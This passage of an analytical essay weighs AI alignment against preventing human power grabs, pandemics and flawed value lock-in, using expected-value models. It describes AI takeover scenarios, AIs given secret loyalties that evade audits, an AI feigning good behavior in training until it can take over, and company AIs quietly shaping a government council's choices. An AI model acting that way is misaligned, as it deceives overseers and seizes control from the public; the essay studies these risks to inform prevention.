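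One critic, in a post on the forum's page for *Existential Choices Debate Week*, doubted that the question was worth discussing in public. The critic argued that few projects predictably help with only one side of it, and that talk of trading extinction against other losses could discourage people who would otherwise support work on existential risk. The first objection applies to work such as preventing wars or improving governments, which plausibly reduces several risks at once, but it applies less to a choice between vaccine research and alignment research. Vaccines do little to prevent a takeover, so the case for them depends more on what happens to the people they save.

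## Compared with a few people seizing power

People who escape both a pandemic and an AI takeover could still lose control of the future to other people. A president, a general or the head of an AI company might use obedient AI systems to seize power and never give it back. Power concentration value, or c, is the expected value of the future after such a seizure, on the same scale as v and h.

In this comparison, h covers only futures in which power stays widely shared, not those in which one person or a small group rules. Preventing an AI takeover then gains h − v, and preventing a human takeover gains h − c. Reducing the risk of human takeover by a percentage point is therefore worth more than reducing the risk of AI takeover by a point if c is lower than v, and less if c is higher.

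### Ruling without other people's help

Large undertakings have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar argues in *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, that AI could remove this limit on what a few people can do. A small group with millions of AI workers wouldn't have to persuade anyone that its aims were good, or even tolerable.

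Other people would also lose their means of resisting. Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to shoot, but this matters much less once machines do both jobs. Governments have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and content, because citizens work and pay taxes. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would largely disappear. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that replacing human labor could weaken voting and consumer choice even without an abrupt takeover.

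AI would strengthen some people more than others. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar explains that a billionaire today can't turn money into labor without limit, since people refuse some tasks and organizations become inefficient as they grow. With AI, a billionaire could buy more computing power to run more copies of an existing AI worker. The company with the best AI would benefit most. If its systems could do AI research, each generation might help build the next, and the company could pull far ahead of its competitors. It might also keep its best systems for itself.

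Almost everyone would have a reason to stop a small group from seizing power, including most people who are powerful today. Hadshar worries that they might not understand what was happening in time. Events could move too fast for people without the best AI to follow, and their AI advisers might favor the companies that built them. In a scenario she made up, a company's AI systems draft most of the proposals that a government council considers, evaluate the options and filter what council members read. The company's executives could seize the council outright, but they don't need to because their AI systems already shape its decisions.

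A few people could also seize power by force. Plotters seldom have to defeat the whole army, because most soldiers want to be on the winning side and will stand aside once they think the plotters have won. Ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Tom Davidson of Forethought says in episode 46 of AXRP (2025), an AI safety podcast, that plotters might need the loyalty of only 10 percent of a country's military AIs if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

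A head of state could demand such loyalty openly, on the grounds that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief. A company would have to hide it, so its AIs would appear to serve the customer while being secretly loyal to one person or a small group. The company would have to keep this secret from outsiders for years and extend its control to hundreds of different military systems. Davidson thinks this might be impossible.

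A coup in one country wouldn't by itself give anyone lasting control of the future. No government today makes all the important decisions, as Hadshar points out, so the new rulers might still need to gain much more power. They would need to gain less if their country led the world in AI.

### Which takeover would leave more

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover, which would put v above c. He argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and that people still benefit from selfish behavior that others don't notice. Developers can choose what to reward in an AI, and they can monitor its actions and even its thoughts more closely than anyone can monitor a person's. He finds current AI systems nicer, more patient and more honest than humans.

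But the AIs that seize power are probably worse than average, for the reasons given earlier, and so are the people. Davidson expects a human who takes over to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness. He also worries about sadism and revenge, which seem less likely in an AI.

How much selection matters depends on how widely values vary. Suppose the quality of people's values follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while AIs average 1. Any person or AI that scores below −1 would seize power given the chance. If AIs vary as much as people do, the AIs that seize power score −1.4 on average, slightly better than the −1.5 of the people who do. If AIs vary three times as much, the ones that seize power average −2.8. The wider spread is plausible because we know that people usually want things like happiness, love, friendship and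 games, but we know much less about what future AIs will want.

Davidson presents a similar graph but thinks it isn't quite right. In his view, whether someone seizes power depends mainly on how much they respect the law, property and other people's freedom, and only somewhat on their long-term goals. He therefore treats a takeover as only moderate evidence that an AI's goals are bad.

Training may also become less favorable. Davidson expects future systems to learn largely from automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward productivity rather than kindness. He thinks these AIs might waste large parts of the future but still create a lot of value by human standards. Some LessWrong commenters on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* were less hopeful. One argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well during training whatever its goals, because good behavior would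 help it survive until it could take over. Training would then fail to select for good goals, and the kindness of current AI systems would be weak evidence about v.

A human ruler's wishes are easier to guess than an AI's. He would have felt pain and affection, so if he thought carefully about the world's future, he might reach conclusions that other people would accept. Hadshar worries that he would skip this reflection and make his current opinions permanent. One reader on LessWrong expected even a bad ruler to want other people around, whether to love him or to fear him, and thought that things could still improve as long as people existed. Another replied that a ruler might find AIs funnier, friendlier and more attractive than people, and replace everyone with them.

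History is only a rough guide here, because every dictator so far has needed other people's cooperation. A ruler who no longer needed it would be less restrained, but he would also have less reason for repression, much of which has served to keep rulers in power.

The value of c could depend heavily on what happens to distant galaxies. One reader thought that power-seeking people rarely have strong preferences about places they will never see, so a dictator might ruin his surroundings while most of the universe turned out well. If he left 90 percent of all resources to free people and wasted the rest, c would be 0.9h, and preventing his takeover would gain only 0.1h. Another reader objected that a determined power-seeker would send probes to collect all reachable matter so that he could live for as long as physics allows. In that case c might be close to zero.

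So it is unclear whether v or c is higher. The argument for v relies heavily on present training methods, and the argument for c relies on examples of rulers who have never had such power.

Which risk is larger overall also depends on how likely each takeover is, not just on c and v. On AXRP, Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups second in importance, behind AI takeover, though in his essay he leans towards AI takeover being less bad. These views are compatible if he thinks AI takeover is more likely. With h at 0.5, c at 0.1 and v at 0.2, AI takeover causes the greater expected loss if it is more than 4/3 as likely as human takeover.

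He thinks additional effort should go first to preventing coups, because so few people work on it. When Hadshar wrote her profile, she knew of a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration and one public grant program, worth $4 million.

### When alignment helps a would-be ruler

People can't rely on an AI to help them seize power unless it does what they want. Some of the AI takeovers that alignment prevents may therefore become human takeovers. If a share q of them do, preventing an AI takeover gains

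(1 − q)h + qc − v

With h at 0.5, c at 0.1 and v at 0.2, the gain is 0.30 if q is zero. If q is 0.3, it is

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.18

The gain is zero when q is (h − v)/(h − c), which is 0.75 here. If q is higher, alignment makes the long-run future worse on average, because it too often replaces a bad outcome with a worse one.

If v and q were both zero, preventing an AI takeover would gain 0.5. Residual value (v) alone reduces this gain to 60 percent, and v and q together reduce it to 36 percent. Suppose alignment started out worth twice as much as the runner-up, and neither v nor q affected the runner-up. Alignment would then still rank first after the discount for v, but would fall behind the runner-up after the discount for both.

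The results for other values of c and v, with h still at 0.5, are:

| c | v | Gain if q = 0 | Gain if q = 30% | Gain if q = 60% | q at which the gain is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 75% |
| −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.06 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.18 | None |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 100% |

A sadistic ruler could make c negative. When c is 0.3, alignment is worthwhile whatever q is, because even a human takeover would be better than an AI takeover. The last row is for someone who thinks both kinds of takeover destroy everything of value. That person has no reason to discount alignment for residual value, but should still discount it by 30 percent if q is 30 percent.

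More generally, q is how many percentage points the risk of human takeover rises for each point that the risk of AI takeover falls. It could be above 1 if trustworthy AI tempted people to seize power in worlds where no AI would have taken over. It is negative for work that reduces both risks.

### Evidence about q

If AI doesn't take over, Taylor's estimates for automation by 2027 imply a 24 percent chance that fewer than 20 people end up with almost all the world's resources, and MacAskill's imply about 20 percent. If the worlds that alignment saves were typical of worlds without an AI takeover, q would be roughly 20 to 24 percent.

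Those worlds may be more dangerous than average. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that anyone who thinks a misaligned AI could overpower humanity should also accept that people in control of an aligned one could do so. An AI is most able to take over when it is far ahead of all other AIs, and its owners would then face little opposition. If several developers had AIs of similar strength, q would probably be lower.

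It also matters whom the AI obeys. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish an AI whose goals match its controllers' goals at one time from an AI that keeps adjusting as their goals change. The second kind is more useful for a long, complicated plan such as a coup. Many current alignment methods give designers fine control over a system's behavior, which they can also use to give it bad goals. A little further training can undo current safeguards. Evidence that AIs reliably refuse unlawful orders, even from their developers, and that retraining can't easily remove this refusal, would therefore lower q.

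Fear of misalignment may currently hold some plotters back. Davidson agrees on AXRP that a president who knew an AI was misaligned would be unwise to put it in charge of an army. The host, Daniel Filan, suggests that the head of an AI company, whose life is probably comfortable, wouldn't want to start a coup with even a 1 in 20 chance that the AI had plans of its own. If alignment research removed such doubts, coups would become more likely. But Davidson expects companies to use their AIs widely without worrying much about misalignment. If so, removing the doubts would lead to few extra coups. It would be useful to know whether governments and companies actually keep AI away from weapons and other sources of power because they don't trust it.

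Davidson also describes a president who wrongly believes that his AIs are loyal. He uses them to stage a coup, and they later replace him. Better alignment would leave him in power, so q would be 1 in this case. The gain would be c − v, or −0.1 in the main example.

Tests for secret loyalties would also help to estimate q. Davidson expects that companies will be able to create secret loyalties before AIs can hide goals of their own, since a company could assign a million AIs to work out how to evade tests. Hadshar notes that researchers have already trained AIs with hidden objectives, though so far these have been simple and easy to detect. If outside auditors could still detect hidden objectives in much more capable systems, fewer companies would risk creating secret loyalties. The auditors would need enough access, and AI tools not much weaker than the company's own.

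### Doubts about the comparison

In a note to her profile, Hadshar says that there is no clean line between human and AI power concentration, and that many scenarios will involve both. A reader on LessWrong similarly argued that any human who takes over will see, decide and act largely through AI, while any AI that takes over will start out inside a human organization. In mixed cases, the expected value lies between c and v. If a dictator has a 40 percent chance of later losing power to his own AIs, his coup is worth 0.6c + 0.4v, or 0.14 in the main example. The difficulty of classifying such cases matters more the further apart c and v are, because the result then depends more on who ends up in charge.

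Hadshar also considers whether power concentration could reduce other risks. A single developer would have no competitors to race against, so it could spend more time on safety. If one country held all the power, war between great powers would no longer be a danger. If only one actor had access to dangerous AI capabilities, terrorists would find it harder to make biological weapons. She answers that other measures could also reduce these risks, and that the struggle to become the sole ruler might make people more reckless.

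Suppose a human takeover would remove all risk of AI takeover, while otherwise AI would take over with probability p. The human takeover would then be better for the long-run future if

c > (1 − p)h + pv

With h at 0.5, v at 0.2 and p at 30 percent, the right-hand side is 0.41, so c would have to be very high. With p at 90 percent and v at 0, it falls to 0.05. Someone that pessimistic about AI who thought a dictator would leave a fifth of h would conclude that dictatorship was the better option. A higher v weakens the argument for dictatorship: if p is still 90 percent but v is 0.2, c would have to be above 0.23.

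This calculation makes a dictator's coup look better than it should, because a coup that depends on AI could itself lead to an AI takeover. Filan points out on AXRP that plotters would have to give their AIs more power, and sooner, than they otherwise would.

Work to prevent human takeover can backfire, as alignment work can. Breaking up a leading AI project might prevent a coup but start a race that ends in AI takeover. If a share r of prevented human takeovers become AI takeovers, the gain from preventing one is (1 − r)h + rv − c. With c at 0.1, v at 0.2 and r at 0.3, this is 0.31, down from 0.40. As long as v is above c, the gain is positive for any r. If c were 0.3 and v were 0.05, the gain would be negative for r above 0.44.

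The future might also turn out all right under concentrated power. Hadshar mentions that AI could make everyone materially rich if the rulers allowed it, and that a ruler might have taken power reluctantly, to stop others from racing to build unsafe AI. She doesn't find these arguments very convincing. Even if everyone now alive became rich, c could still be low, because it depends mostly on what happens to the resources of other stars and galaxies.

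### Measures that guard against both

Two safety measures that prevent the same number of AI takeovers can differ greatly in value. Suppose a training method makes AIs more obedient and has a q of 0.3. It gains 0.18 for each AI takeover it prevents, as before. Suppose an auditing method also prevents one human takeover for every two AI takeovers it prevents. Its q is −0.5, and it gains

1.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.50

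The auditing method would be the better choice even if it prevented only half as many AI takeovers.

Audits are 80,000 Hours' main example of a measure that works against both risks. An auditor looking for hidden goals might find them whether they arose by accident or an executive planted them. Better security inside AI companies makes it harder for insiders to tamper with a system and for outsiders to steal it. Hadshar grants that security also slows the spread of AI, which concentrates power somewhat, but she expects the overall effect to be good. She also recommends training AIs to follow the law. A law-abiding AI would refuse to help with a coup and would have the same reason not to stage its own.

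Davidson suggests on AXRP that companies separate the staff who shape an AI's personality from the staff who test it, because anyone who can read the tests can train the AI to pass them.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use the term "uniform improvements" for social changes that reduce one risk without increasing the other. Their candidates include slowing the race between companies and countries, requiring outside experts to assess an AI before its release, and making companies liable for the harm their systems cause. They expect such measures to involve fewer trade-offs than technical alignment work does.

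Some proposals are harder to judge. If a company publishes its model's weights, more people can study the model's safety and no single group controls it, but anyone can remove its safeguards. Stricter government oversight makes it harder for executives to seize power but may make it easier for officials. Hadshar's proposals for sharing control include giving legislatures and auditors access to the most capable systems and building data centers in several democracies.

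## Compared with improving the futures humans control

People could avoid every kind of takeover and still make poor use of the future. They might settle many galaxies and use them for things of little worth, or make bad laws permanent before anyone noticed their flaws. Work to prevent this has value only if humans stay in control, so a higher v moves it up the ranking only by lowering the value of alignment. From here on, h again covers every future that humans control, including those under a dictator.

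### Surviving and Flourishing

In August 2025 MacAskill published a simple model for comparing the two kinds of work. The expected value of the future is roughly

S × F

S, for Surviving, is the probability of getting through this century without losing nearly all of the future's value. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we survive, on the usual scale from extinction to the best feasible future. In his main example, S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, so the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

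Ending all risk of non-survival would raise S to 1 and the total to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Closing the gap between the expected future and the best feasible one would raise F to 1 and the total to 0.80, a gain of 0.72. The gap is therefore a problem 36 times as large as the risk. Nobody could solve either problem completely, but the ratio is the same whenever both are reduced by the same percentage. Removing 1 percent of the risk gains 0.0002, while removing 1 percent of the gap gains 0.0072.

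The model treats non-survival as worth nothing. Suppose instead that all of the 20 percent risk is a risk of AI takeover, that h is 0.1, and that a takeover leaves 0.05. Ending the risk then gains

0.2 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.01

which is half as much as before. The gain from closing the shortfall in human-controlled futures is still 0.72, so the ratio doubles to 72. In general, the ratio is

S(1 − h) / ((1 − S)(h − v))

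MacAskill also gives a range of estimates he considers reasonable. The last column below adds the effect of a takeover that leaves half the value of a future humans control, again assuming takeover is the only risk.

| S | h | Size of shortfall relative to risk, v = 0 | The same if v/h = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 36 | 72 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 361 | 722 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9,801 | 19,602 |

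He thinks the shortfall is about 100 times as large a problem as the risk. If h is 0.1 and v is 0, takeover is the larger problem only if its probability is above 90 percent. If v is 0.05, the probability has to be above about 95 percent.

These ratios depend heavily on how good the best feasible future is, which nobody knows. Suppose researchers discover that the same matter and energy could support ten times as much well-being as anyone had thought, but neither humans nor AIs become any more likely to use them that way. Every ordinary future then scores a tenth of what it did, so h falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and v from 0.05 to 0.005. The residual ratio stays at 50 percent, and the comparison between alignment and pandemic prevention doesn't change. But the shortfall grows from 72 to 792 times the size of the takeover problem.

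### Neglectedness and tractability

Size is only one of the three measures, and the other two support opposite conclusions. MacAskill guesses that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on Surviving. Most people badly want to stay alive. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million, which implies that Americans would together pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1-percentage-point chance of a catastrophe that killed all of them. MacAskill expects part of this demand to turn into spending as the dangers become more obvious, but he sees no similar demand for putting distant galaxies to their best use.

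He also guesses that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel. A foundation can pay for alignment research by itself, but rules about AI rights or the ownership of space need the agreement of governments, often many of them. Some of the necessary changes would go against the interests of people alive today, who may prefer that AIs have no rights. And many decisions will come later, when AIs can do much of the thinking, so early work may be irrelevant.

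MacAskill says that if his case fails, it probably fails on tractability. His main reason for optimism is that he was once just as sceptical about work on AI takeover, when there was almost nowhere to give money or find a job. Research and new organizations made that field tractable, and he expects the same to happen with work on improving the futures humans control. But this is only one precedent, and people are more likely to remember the fields that became tractable than those that didn't.

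The guesses about neglectedness and tractability each span a factor of ten, so they cancel only roughly. Work on Flourishing could be 100 times as neglected as work on Surviving and only 10 times less tractable, or 10 times as neglected and 100 times less tractable. A 36-fold difference in size could therefore become anything from 3.6-fold to 360-fold. MacAskill concludes only that Flourishing is at least in the same ballpark as Surviving, a much weaker claim than his numbers would allow.

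Residual value (v) matters less here than uncertainty about tractability. In the main example, the two causes are equally worthwhile if cutting the shortfall by 1 percent takes 36 times as many resources as cutting takeover risk by 1 percent. If v is 0.05, they are equally worthwhile at 72 times. Only someone whose estimate of this ratio lies between 36 and 72 should switch causes because of v, and hardly anyone can estimate it that precisely.

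### A takeover that counts as survival

By MacAskill's definition, humanity often survives an AI takeover, though most readers would assume it hasn't. A takeover that left 1 percent of the value of the best feasible future would be at ten times his near-zero threshold of 0.1 percent (0.001), so it would count as survival and its low value would reduce F.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of takeover and no other danger, and human-controlled futures are worth 0.1. The example treats every takeover as having the same value:

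| Value left after takeover | S | F | Gain from ending takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0009 | 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.0198 |
| 0.0011 | 1 | 0.080 | 0.0198 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.082 | 0.0180 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.0100 |

Between the top two rows, the takeover gets only trivially better, but S jumps from 80 to 100 percent and alignment becomes work on Flourishing instead of Surviving. The gain from preventing takeover barely changes, because it depends on h − v, not on whether the takeover is counted under S or F. Someone who saw only that S was 1 might conclude that alignment work was no longer needed, even though it would be one of the ways to raise F.

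MacAskill is aware of the problem. When discussing AIs that would displace aliens, he says he doesn't want to make the case for Flourishing simply by reclassifying work against takeover. He defends his awkward division by pointing out that classic takeover scenarios, in which essentially all value is lost, still count as non-survival. But people who disagree about v disagree about whether a takeover would be like those scenarios. A reader can't tell from S alone how likely MacAskill thinks takeover is, or how bad he thinks it would be.

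Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that to think AI takeover is bad for the long run, one has to judge that an AI civilization would be worse than a human-controlled one. The paper suggests there is no strong reason to trust this judgement while refusing to judge whether a future dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China. It holds that human-controlled futures also vary enormously in value, even if human societies resemble each other more than they resemble an AI civilization.

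A score near zero is also a poor guide to what a future would be like to live in. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two essays in MacAskill's series with him, warned against picturing such futures as barren. A world that achieved a hundred-thousandth of what was possible could still contain far more joy and discovery than there has ever been. By MacAskill's definition, a takeover that led to such a world would count as a failure to survive.

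### Whether futures come in only two kinds

The threshold would matter much less if Dichotomy were true and almost no futures fell between the nearly worthless and the extremely good. If no one can produce a future in between, the only way to improve the long run is to make extremely good futures more likely, so Maxipok would be sound advice.

If Dichotomy were true and human control reliably led to a good future, a v/h of 30 percent would mean a 30 percent chance of an excellent AI civilization, not a civilization 30 percent as good as the human one. *Beyond Existential Risk* examines three possible grounds for Dichotomy and rejects them all, though it finds each worth taking seriously. The three grounds have different implications for v and h.

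### Convergence on good values

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would drift towards the best possible track over time. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a civilization good enough to achieve 1 percent of possible value would go on to achieve something like 90 percent. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. On this view, h is close to the probability that humans start out good enough to drift towards the best track.

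The effect on v depends on the source of the pull. If some moral arguments would convince any careful thinker, AIs that reflected on their values would accept them too, and v could be close to h. If the pull comes from something that humans share and AIs lack, such as empathy, h could be high while v stayed near zero. But empathy would have to lead everyone to the same narrow target, and so far it hasn't brought people to agree about ethics. The more plausible kinds of convergence therefore seem to raise v along with h.

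MacAskill and Assadi object that a ruler need not converge on good values. A dictator who lived forever might learn what was good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear that they would change his mind. An AI in lasting control could likewise understand ethics and still pursue other goals.

A more careful version of the argument relies on wealth. Many people want private goods and also care a little about doing good. Private goods bring less and less satisfaction as people get more of them, but there is always more good to do. Suppose someone's satisfaction is

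ln x + 0.001y

where x is private spending and y is moral spending. The next unit of private spending adds 1/x, so once x reaches 1,000, moral spending adds more. A person with 1,000 units spends nothing on morality, one with 10,000 spends 90 percent, and one with a million spends 99.9 percent. Even weak concern for others could therefore direct most of the resources in space, which would make h high.

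MacAskill and Assadi answer that some selfish desires have no limit. People might want to live as long as physics allows, or to collect galaxies for their own sake. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, their combined demand for resources is unlimited, even though winning would satisfy any one of them. People who do spend on morality might also be wrong about what is good and, for example, build endless temples to a favorite god.

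An AI is more likely than a person to have wants that can never be fully satisfied. If a system values each extra paperclip as much as the last, and values helping people at a constant but lower rate, it will always prefer making another paperclip to helping people. Its slight kindness would then add nothing to v, whereas the same kindness would add a great deal if the AI's other goals were easy to satisfy. The argument from wealth therefore gives a reason to find out whether they would be.

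### An upper limit on value

Dichotomy might also hold because goodness has an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future in which a hundred billion people are alive at any one time. They are very happy and free, live in peace, and have restored the natural world. By common-sense standards, this future seems to have at least a significant share of the value of the best possible one, even though it would leave most of the universe unused.

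On this view an AI could take nearly everything and leave most of the value. Suppose humans in control would create 1,000 units of well-being, while an AI that seized the galaxies but left people a pleasant Earth would allow 3 units. If value is proportional to well-being, v/h is 0.3 percent. Now suppose that a total well-being of x has a value of

x/(x + 1)

which can never exceed 1. Human control is then worth 0.999 and the takeover 0.75, so v/h is 75 percent. Whether the AI spared people and treated them well would matter far more than what it did with the stars.

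This works only if the ceiling on value is low enough for most surviving civilizations to come close to it, but well above the value of the present world. If the present world is already close, protecting the future gains little. A ceiling would also make the value of a life today depend on how many happy beings exist at other times and places, including ancient societies and aliens, which MacAskill and Assadi find absurd.

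They add that if the universe already contains a very large population, someone who believes in a ceiling may act much like someone who doesn't. With a million units of alien well-being in the total, humans could add only a little, and the curve is almost straight over such a short stretch. In the example, v/h falls back to 0.3 percent. But this depends on the shape of the curve. The paper's own example of a bounded function, the hyperbolic tangent, flattens so quickly that v/h would stay close to 100 percent.

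They also point out that suffering doesn't seem to have a matching limit. A hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad, and roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. If goodness has a limit near the level of a happy Earth and badness has none, even a tiny chance of widespread hell could make the expected value of survival negative. Futures would then range from good to extremely bad, which isn't what Dichotomy requires.

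### Best uses far above the rest

The last possible reason to accept Dichotomy is that the best uses of resources produce far more value than other likely uses. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever yields the most value per unit of resources "valorium". If the best uses yield more than a thousand times as much value as the average of the other positive uses, a civilization that doesn't aim for valorium will produce almost no value by comparison.

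This could push both v and h towards zero without determining v/h. Suppose valorium yields 1 per unit of resources and everything else yields 0.001. If neither humans nor AIs make any valorium, v and h are both 0.001 and v/h is 100 percent. If humans devote 1 percent of resources to it and AIs devote none, h rises to 0.011 and v/h falls to 9 percent. Most of the possible value is lost in both cases. In the second case, persuading people to devote 2 percent instead of 1 would do about as much good as preventing an otherwise certain takeover.

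The fact that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless is a bad reason to accept this view, because it doesn't follow that nearly all likely arrangements are worthless. MacAskill and Assadi note that nearly all arrangements of matter also fail to be working cars, yet General Motors is quite likely to make one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) similarly notes that few shapes of metal fly, but flight is common because engineers aim for it.

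Someone can make the same mistake and underestimate v by treating an AI's goals as a random draw from all possible goals rather than from those its training is likely to produce. A narrow target lowers v more than h only if humans are more likely than the AI to aim at it.

The direct evidence is mixed, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. In one survey, over half of respondents said that their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as the next, which suggests a few extreme peaks. But sensations such as brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the light or sound that causes them, and pleasure may work similarly. Evolution may also have kept human joy well below what is possible. An animal can lose its whole reproductive future in minutes but can't gain anything comparable so fast, so extreme pain was more useful to it than equally extreme pleasure.

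### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if the best uses of resources are worth far more than the rest, different groups could end up with different parts of space. MacAskill and Assadi think that a group holding a star system could probably defend it against much stronger attackers, so the first division might last. If groups that make valorium held 30 percent of the resources, the future would be worth about 0.3. Giving them another 1 percent would improve it slightly and permanently, and Dichotomy rules out improvements of that kind.

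An AI takeover could also end with the AI and humans dividing the reachable galaxies. If the AI kept 95 percent for something worthless, and humans used their 5 percent as well as they would have used the whole, v would be 0.05h. This would be a guaranteed 5 percent of the value rather than a 5 percent chance of all of it. Division might also make human futures more predictable. If thousands of groups with different values each took a share, their good and bad choices would tend to average out. The outcome of a takeover by a single AI would be less predictable, because it would depend on one set of goals.

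Uncertainty about ethics is another reason for doubt. Someone unsure whether futures fall into two clusters or spread out evenly should average the two possibilities, and the average will usually have plenty of probability in the middle. Suppose h is 0.5 and v is 0.01 if futures fall into two clusters, and h is 0.3 and v is 0.2 if they spread out evenly. With equal confidence in each, h averages 0.4 and v averages 0.105, so v/h is about 26 percent.

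This changes if more is at stake when there are two clusters. If everything in that case counted ten times as much, v/h would fall to about 6 percent. MacAskill and Assadi grant that some ways of comparing moral theories lead to this kind of weighting, but they object that nothing limits the factor to ten. A theory on which the best uses are 100,000 times better than the rest would outweigh one on which they are 1,000 times better, unless it were at least 100 times less credible, and there is always a more extreme theory. It would be strange to set the budget for alignment by whichever theory put the best uses furthest above the rest.

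So Dichotomy, as MacAskill and Assadi define it, is probably false, and v/h could be intermediate in an actual outcome, not just as an average over all-or-nothing outcomes. Such outcomes aren't necessarily likely, though, and a single AI with one fixed goal is one of the cases where an all-or-nothing result is most plausible.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

The best reply to the paper comes from Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*. He says that it makes no sense to call Maxipok false, because any rule of thumb will sometimes give the wrong answer. It should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might use. An example in which Maxipok recommends a harmful world government shows only that the rule has exceptions.

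Cotton-Barratt also thinks MacAskill and Assadi made Dichotomy stronger than Maxipok needs. He finds a weaker version more plausible, in which most lock-ins that would predictably move the world away from the best outcomes would leave it less than 10 percent as good as it would otherwise have been. Such events would count as existential catastrophes, so Maxipok already recommends preventing them. He accepts some exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilization that uses it well and one that doesn't.

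If takeover is a typical case of this, v/h is below 10 percent and alignment keeps more than 90 percent of its worth. Cotton-Barratt's standard for a catastrophe is also looser than MacAskill's. If h is 0.1, a takeover that left 0.005 would keep only 5 percent of the value, so Cotton-Barratt would count it as a catastrophe, but MacAskill would count it as survival.

His defense of Maxipok seems right, but it supports prioritizing alignment less than it first appears to. If humans could also lock in something that destroys over 90 percent of the future's value, Maxipok would be a reason to prevent that too, but would give no reason to put AI takeover first. His disagreement with MacAskill and Assadi would then be largely about what to call the work.

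Cotton-Barratt, though, says that before giving up Maxipok he would want guidance on how to find better options, not merely proof that some exist. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes that people work on "grand challenges", meaning events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. This threshold is low. If the risk of takeover is 20 percent, cutting it by one percentage point would meet the threshold unless v/h were above about 90 percent. Alignment therefore qualifies on almost any view of v, but so do a great many other things, and the rule provides no way to rank them.

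### Locking in values

The main rival to alignment that MacAskill and Assadi have in mind is work on what becomes permanent while humans are still in charge. Forethought describes how a dominant country could make a constitution last indefinitely. The country would train an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give that AI authority over a police force and army made up of AIs and robots. It would store copies of the AI in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. Whenever a later version had to interpret the text, officials could reload the original to check that the later version's aims hadn't drifted, as if American courts could ask James Madison what he meant.

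The constitution might be good in most respects but contain one serious error. For instance, it might define digital minds as property at a time when few people think they can suffer. Trillions of digital minds could then be property for as long as civilization lasts, even if no AI ever disobeyed anyone.

A common objection is that only extinction has lasting effects, because the effects of everything else fade over millions of years. If so, neither the constitution nor an AI takeover would matter much. An AI civilization would continue after humans were gone, and if nobody can predict how civilizations develop, there is no reason to expect it to be worse than a human one, so v/h would be 100 percent. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that people who hold this view should try to prevent the end of civilization rather than work on alignment. Anyone who thinks an AI's goals could last for a billion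 years has to allow that an AI-enforced constitution could too.

MacAskill expects events this century to settle about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, and thinks most of that will come from things other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. These are personal judgements, but an example shows how such work could compete. Suppose the risk of takeover is 20 percent and v is 0.05. If humans keep control, there is an even chance that they lock in a flawed constitution. The future is worth 0.04 if they do and 0.16 if they don't, so h is 0.10. A campaign for a clause that forces each generation to renew the constitution cuts the chance of lock-in from 50 to 45 percent. It gains

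0.8 × 0.05 × (0.16 − 0.04) = 0.0048

Alignment work would have to cut the risk of takeover by 9.6 percentage points to gain as much. If takeovers left nothing of value, a cut of 4.8 points would be enough.

The two kinds of work also affect each other. If the flawed constitution were certain, h would be 0.04, and preventing a takeover that would leave a future worth 0.05 would make the long run slightly worse. If people were certain to avoid that constitution, h would be 0.16, and each point of takeover risk would matter more than twice as much as it does with even odds. Alignment can also make it easier to lock in such a constitution, just as it can make a coup easier.

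## Moral views on which residual value counts for little, or is negative

Residual value lowers the priority of alignment only if good lives in an AI civilization can morally make up for what humans lose. If a takeover killed eight billion people and a trillion happy AIs followed, a total utilitarian would weigh the AIs' happiness against the deaths, but many people would refuse to. Some care mainly about people alive today, who gain nothing from the happiness of whoever replaces them, and some care about the survival of humanity itself. Others count what happens in an AI civilization but give most weight to its suffering, so on their view v may be negative.

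### People alive now

On the present-people view, what matters is how things go for people who already exist or soon will. The relevant ratio is the share of their future well-being that they would keep after a takeover. Suppose they would each have 100 good years with aligned AI, and a takeover would kill half of them and leave the others 40 good years each. They would keep 20 percent, so alignment would retain 80 percent of its worth. That figure doesn't depend on whether the AIs are conscious or create anything valuable later, but it would fall if we had evidence that an AI in control would spare people.

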